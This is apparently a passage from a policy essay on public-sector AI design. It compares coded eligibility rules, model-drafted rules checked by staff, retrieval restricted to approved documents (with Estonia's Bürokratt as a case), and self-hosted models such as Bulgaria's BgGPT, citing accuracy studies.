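This design can still produce a wrong result if the model gets the facts wrong. Suppose an applicant has moved house, and the model overlooks her payslip on page 40 of a blurry scan. In the two-factor formula described earlier, this mistake raises her result from 18% to 33%, above the 25% threshold, so the tool sends her application for review. The formula and the arithmetic are both correct, so an auditor who has only the stored facts would get 33% on every replay and find nothing wrong. The office therefore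 has to keep the documents too.

Recalculating a result won't catch a misread fact if both calculations start from it. *Time as Structure* (2026) extracted rules and dates from legal documents, then had a language model turn the rules into programs that recalculated the dates. Only 16 of 45 documents produced values that could be compared. Of those values, 14 agreed, which showed only that the arithmetic was consistent. The other 6 conflicted, and one conflict exposed a duration misread because of a scanning error.

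Quotations are better evidence. In the system that Handschuh and colleagues use, the model can supply a quotation for each fact, and software checks that the quotation appears in the document and contains the value. This would catch an invented wage but not an overlooked payslip, because the model gives no quotation for a fact it missed. But the system by default treats a missing fact as unknown, not false, so before any score is calculated, a careful designer could have it ask for the payslip from the applicant, who is the person most likely to know that it's on page 40.

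A model that runs the conversation may also omit useful questions. *Getting in the Door* (2024) tested language models on intake for legal aid. An expert judged the overall result correct in 73% of cases but found useful follow-up questions missing in 63%. The expert still gave the tool full marks for clarity and satisfaction. Current models probably do better, but an office can avoid most of this risk by making the model work through a fixed list of questions.

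*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested the whole design on tax law. Models turned descriptions of tax cases into facts for statutes that people had already coded, and this worked well. When the models also had to code some of the rules, the smaller ones solved at most a few cases. But OpenAI's o3 got its best results this way, which suggests that stronger models can help write the rules too.

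### Letting the model draft rules that people check

Rules as code means publishing an official version of a law or policy that a computer can run. New Zealand and Denmark began such work in 2018, and the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. Most projects are still pilots, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A language model can speed up the work by drafting the code from the policy manual. Policy staff and programmers then check the draft, and an ordinary program applies the checked rules to each case without the model.

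The office can publish the finished rules, and an auditor can replay any case exactly. Officials also approve each rule before it affects anyone. Their check is therefore more valuable than a signature on one case, but a mistake in it is also more dangerous. Colorado's programmers, working without AI, put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments on American benefits rules, which two Georgetown University teams ran in 2024 and early 2025 using GPT-4o. In one, the model filled in a template of food stamp rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Relying on its training alone, it got none of the income or asset limits right. It did much better on rules that are the same nationwide, such as work requirements. When software supplied passages from the states' policy documents, the model got everything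 right except one category in each state. In Georgia, that category was how long a household stays approved before it must renew. The document collection lacked the relevant passage, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the field blank.

Writing a working program was harder. The researchers gave the model the correct policy text and asked for code to determine whether a food stamp applicant in Georgia has to register for work. With a short prompt, the model wrote code that gave incorrect results. With a detailed prompt, the results were partly correct. When the model first summarized the policy and outlined the logic, the program it then wrote didn't run.

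Coding models have improved a lot since then, so a current one would probably do much better, but the result would still be hard to check. The researchers had no test cases written by policy experts and had to assess the programs by hand. In another of their experiments, GPT-4o summarized official benefits documents, and its summaries averaged above 4 out of 5 for accuracy in every state and programme but only between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. A reviewer who reads only the draft code can easily miss a rule that was left out, so she needs to go through the law and find where the code implements each provision.

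Software can do only part of this checking. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. That code followed the language's grammar but could still have contained the wrong income limit. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites another experiment, in which AI agents coded European data protection rules and most failures came from choices about how to represent legal concepts, not from faulty logic. In a benefits office, such a choice might be whether "household" includes a student who comes home only for the holidays, which a programmer can't settle by running the code.

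Writing a second version of the rules can expose omissions in an existing tool. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that a Catala version of French family benefits matched the government's official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, an existing tool. Test cases help more when they include intermediate results. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a method that checks the output of model-written tax code against the correct value in every cell of a form, so reviewers can trace a wrong total to the line that caused it.

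Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) argue in *Confidently Wrong* for running coded rules instead of asking a model to apply the law each time. They tested rules with nested exceptions, where one exception can cancel another. On 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven wrong in March 2026, and it got the same seven wrong in all ten repeat runs. By April it got only one wrong, although its name hadn't changed. Their own program got every question right, but this is weak evidence because they marked it against the rules it was built to follow. The program also beat three leading models on 949 cases from an outside legal benchmark.

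Their company, Aethis, sells this system, and newer models may have closed the gap. A more lasting advantage is that the program's answers change only when someone changes its rules. Aethis is trying the system in a UK immigration pilot, where it prepares eligibility assessments and solicitors make the decisions.

### Restricting answers to approved documents

Many questions that people ask a public body don't require a decision, so there is no score to preserve. The office can still choose the sources for the answers. Software searches a collection that the office maintains and passes the passages most relevant to each question to the model, which writes an answer with citations. Outsiders can inspect the collection, and a log can show which passages the model received. They still can't tell from these why the model interpreted a passage as it did, and nobody approves each answer before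 the public sees it.

The weak point of this design is coverage. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, using a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service was preparing to relaunch before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. Its collection held about 670 relevant articles, all from 2011 to 2013. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from this collection and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 262 of the first set of answers and 187 of the second.

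| | Curated collection | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Factually accurate, among answers that addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The rates of flagged sources are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a curated article only for being outdated and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Still, reviewers found an unsuitable source in more than a third of web answers, which is a bad result for a public service. The figures in the last two rows also cover different questions for each method, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

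When the curated version failed to answer, it usually replied that the collection didn't have enough information. That is much better than an invented answer, but somebody still has to help the person who asked. If 200 people a day asked a benefits office questions and the results were similar, about 100 would still need a member of staff. A more current collection would reduce that number, but staff would have to spend time maintaining it.

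Telling a model to use good sources is a poor substitute for restricting which sources it can use. When Einarsson and colleagues gave the web version a list of trusted sites, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. An office that wants answers only from its own documents therefore has to block other sources in the software. Even then, it needs to test the answers. New York's MyCity chatbot drew on more than 2,000 official pages and still gave illegal advice.

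### Estonia's Bürokratt changes course

Bürokratt, the Estonian government's network of chatbots, is moving to this design while in use. Staff at each agency used to teach its chatbot a fixed set of questions and answers, which they had to keep updating. In the new version, a language model interprets each question and answers it from sources the agency has chosen. A central classifier is meant to pass questions to the right agency's assistant, and a person takes over when the chatbot can't help. The state's electronic identity service was the first to adopt the new version. The authority that runs Bürokratt says the new version gives better answers with less upkeep, according to Apolitical.

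Rystrøm and colleagues class the original tool as hand-coded, though Apolitical's account mentions machine learning. Either way, an official could read every prepared answer before a citizen saw it. With the language model, an official can approve the sources but can't approve the wording of each answer beforehand. Handschuh and colleagues describe a way to keep that advance review, in which the model only chooses a passage and the software displays it word for word. The answers would be stiffer, but the design might still be worthwhile for questions about deadlines or appeal rights.

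Estonia has kept some transparency because Bürokratt's developers have published its code and their work plans since 2022 (RIA, *Virtual assistant brings the benefits of technologies to every citizen*, 2022). Outsiders can therefore study how the system handles a question, even if they can't read the language model's reasoning.

The quality of the sources is less certain. A survey for the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) found that as many as a third of public bodies were not actively improving their data. An agency could switch to the new Bürokratt to reduce maintenance and then neglect the documents its answers depend on.

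OECD's *Burokratt* (2025) reports that the Bürokratt network was in use in 22 public service settings by March 2026, and that its managers track how many questions it answers correctly. Accuracy is the right thing to measure, but few results are public. In November 2026 the justice and digital ministry gave Bürokratt a yellow rating in a review that warned against using three other AI apps altogether, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026).

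The next stage would give the model more to do. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* describes plans for personalised agents from 2026, which might, for example, file an application, according to Apolitical. Estonia could limit the risk by letting the agent fill in the form while the agency's existing software checks eligibility. The agent could still enter the wrong income, so the citizen should see and confirm the facts before the agent submits them.

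### Running a model the office controls

None of these designs stops a provider from changing or withdrawing the model. An office can prevent that by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Caseworkers' prompts then go to the office's server, which stores the full record and returns the answer. The office can keep the same version for as long as it needs to replay old cases and move to a new one after its own tests.

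An office that runs the model on its own server can give auditors access that a commercial service may not. If the model answers "review" or "no review", the office can save the probability the model gave each answer and send cases near 50% to a caseworker, because a small change could have reversed those answers. The probability doesn't measure how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations, but the office still has no readable rule or training data to disclose.

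After a pilot, Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency began introducing a system from INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, to help provide information and prepare replies to citizens and businesses. Digital Watch's *Bulgaria becomes first country to deploy a national AI model* identifies the model as BgGPT and reports that the rollout covers the central office and seven regional directorates. INSAIT has released versions of BgGPT for download, so a public body can keep a fixed copy. But a local developer can update a model as easily as a foreign one, so the agency still has to decide who may change its model and when.

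The main drawback is that the office needs suitable hardware, which may sit idle at night, and people who can secure and maintain it. A frozen model also keeps its mistakes. For a small county, sharing a server with other counties would be more realistic than running one alone, as long as each county can choose when to change model versions.

### When the old rules aren't worth keeping

The strongest objection to combining a model with an older tool is that the office then has to maintain both. Every change in the law requires new code and tests, and the model that reads the documents needs testing as well. The combination may not be more accurate, either. Handschuh and colleagues report that a model alone did as well as the combined system, or better, in some of their measurements.

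Coded rules are cheap to run, but this saves a benefits office little money. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which used model-written rules to assess company founders, points out that the model's cost stays the same whether the rules run on 1,000 people or 100,000. But at 8 cents per application, having a model judge 100,000 applications a year costs $8,000, far less than the salary of someone who maintains the rules.

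Keeping the old tool also keeps its errors. In the side-by-side trial imagined earlier, the chatbot was right in 50 of the 100 cases that the scoring tool got wrong. If the office uses the chatbot only to supply the tool's twelve facts, it loses most of those corrections and keeps only those where the tool's mistake came from a misread document. For example, the tool has no field for a letter explaining why an applicant left her job, even though the letter may matter a great deal.

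The office can recover some of these cases by letting the model request a review but not cancel one. Handschuh and colleagues call a similar arrangement a "Fail-Safe Union", in which the strictest verdict applies. An application that scored 9 would still go to a caseworker if the model found something the formula ignores. This adds work for caseworkers, and some applicants would wait longer because of reviews they didn't need.

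Offices that keep rigid rules also lose the flexibility that attracted many of them to general-purpose models. Buenos Aires prosecutors moved away from Prometea partly because each new type of case needed more training. There is a strong case against keeping the old tool for work such as translating letters, summarizing public comments or drafting replies to unusual complaints, because such work has no formula worth preserving and a person can often correct a poor draft before it does harm. Rules also work badly for questions of judgment, such as whether someone had a good reason to miss an appointment, though a caseworker should answer those herself.

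The objection is much weaker for income limits, payment amounts and deadlines, where the law already specifies the calculation and the same mistake can affect thousands of people. Coding a rule is also easier to justify when a programme handles many cases. If coding and checking a rule takes 200 hours, that is about seven seconds per case in the first year for a programme with 100,000 applications a year. For a small hardship fund with 50 applicants, it is four hours per case, and a caseworker could decide most of them in less time.
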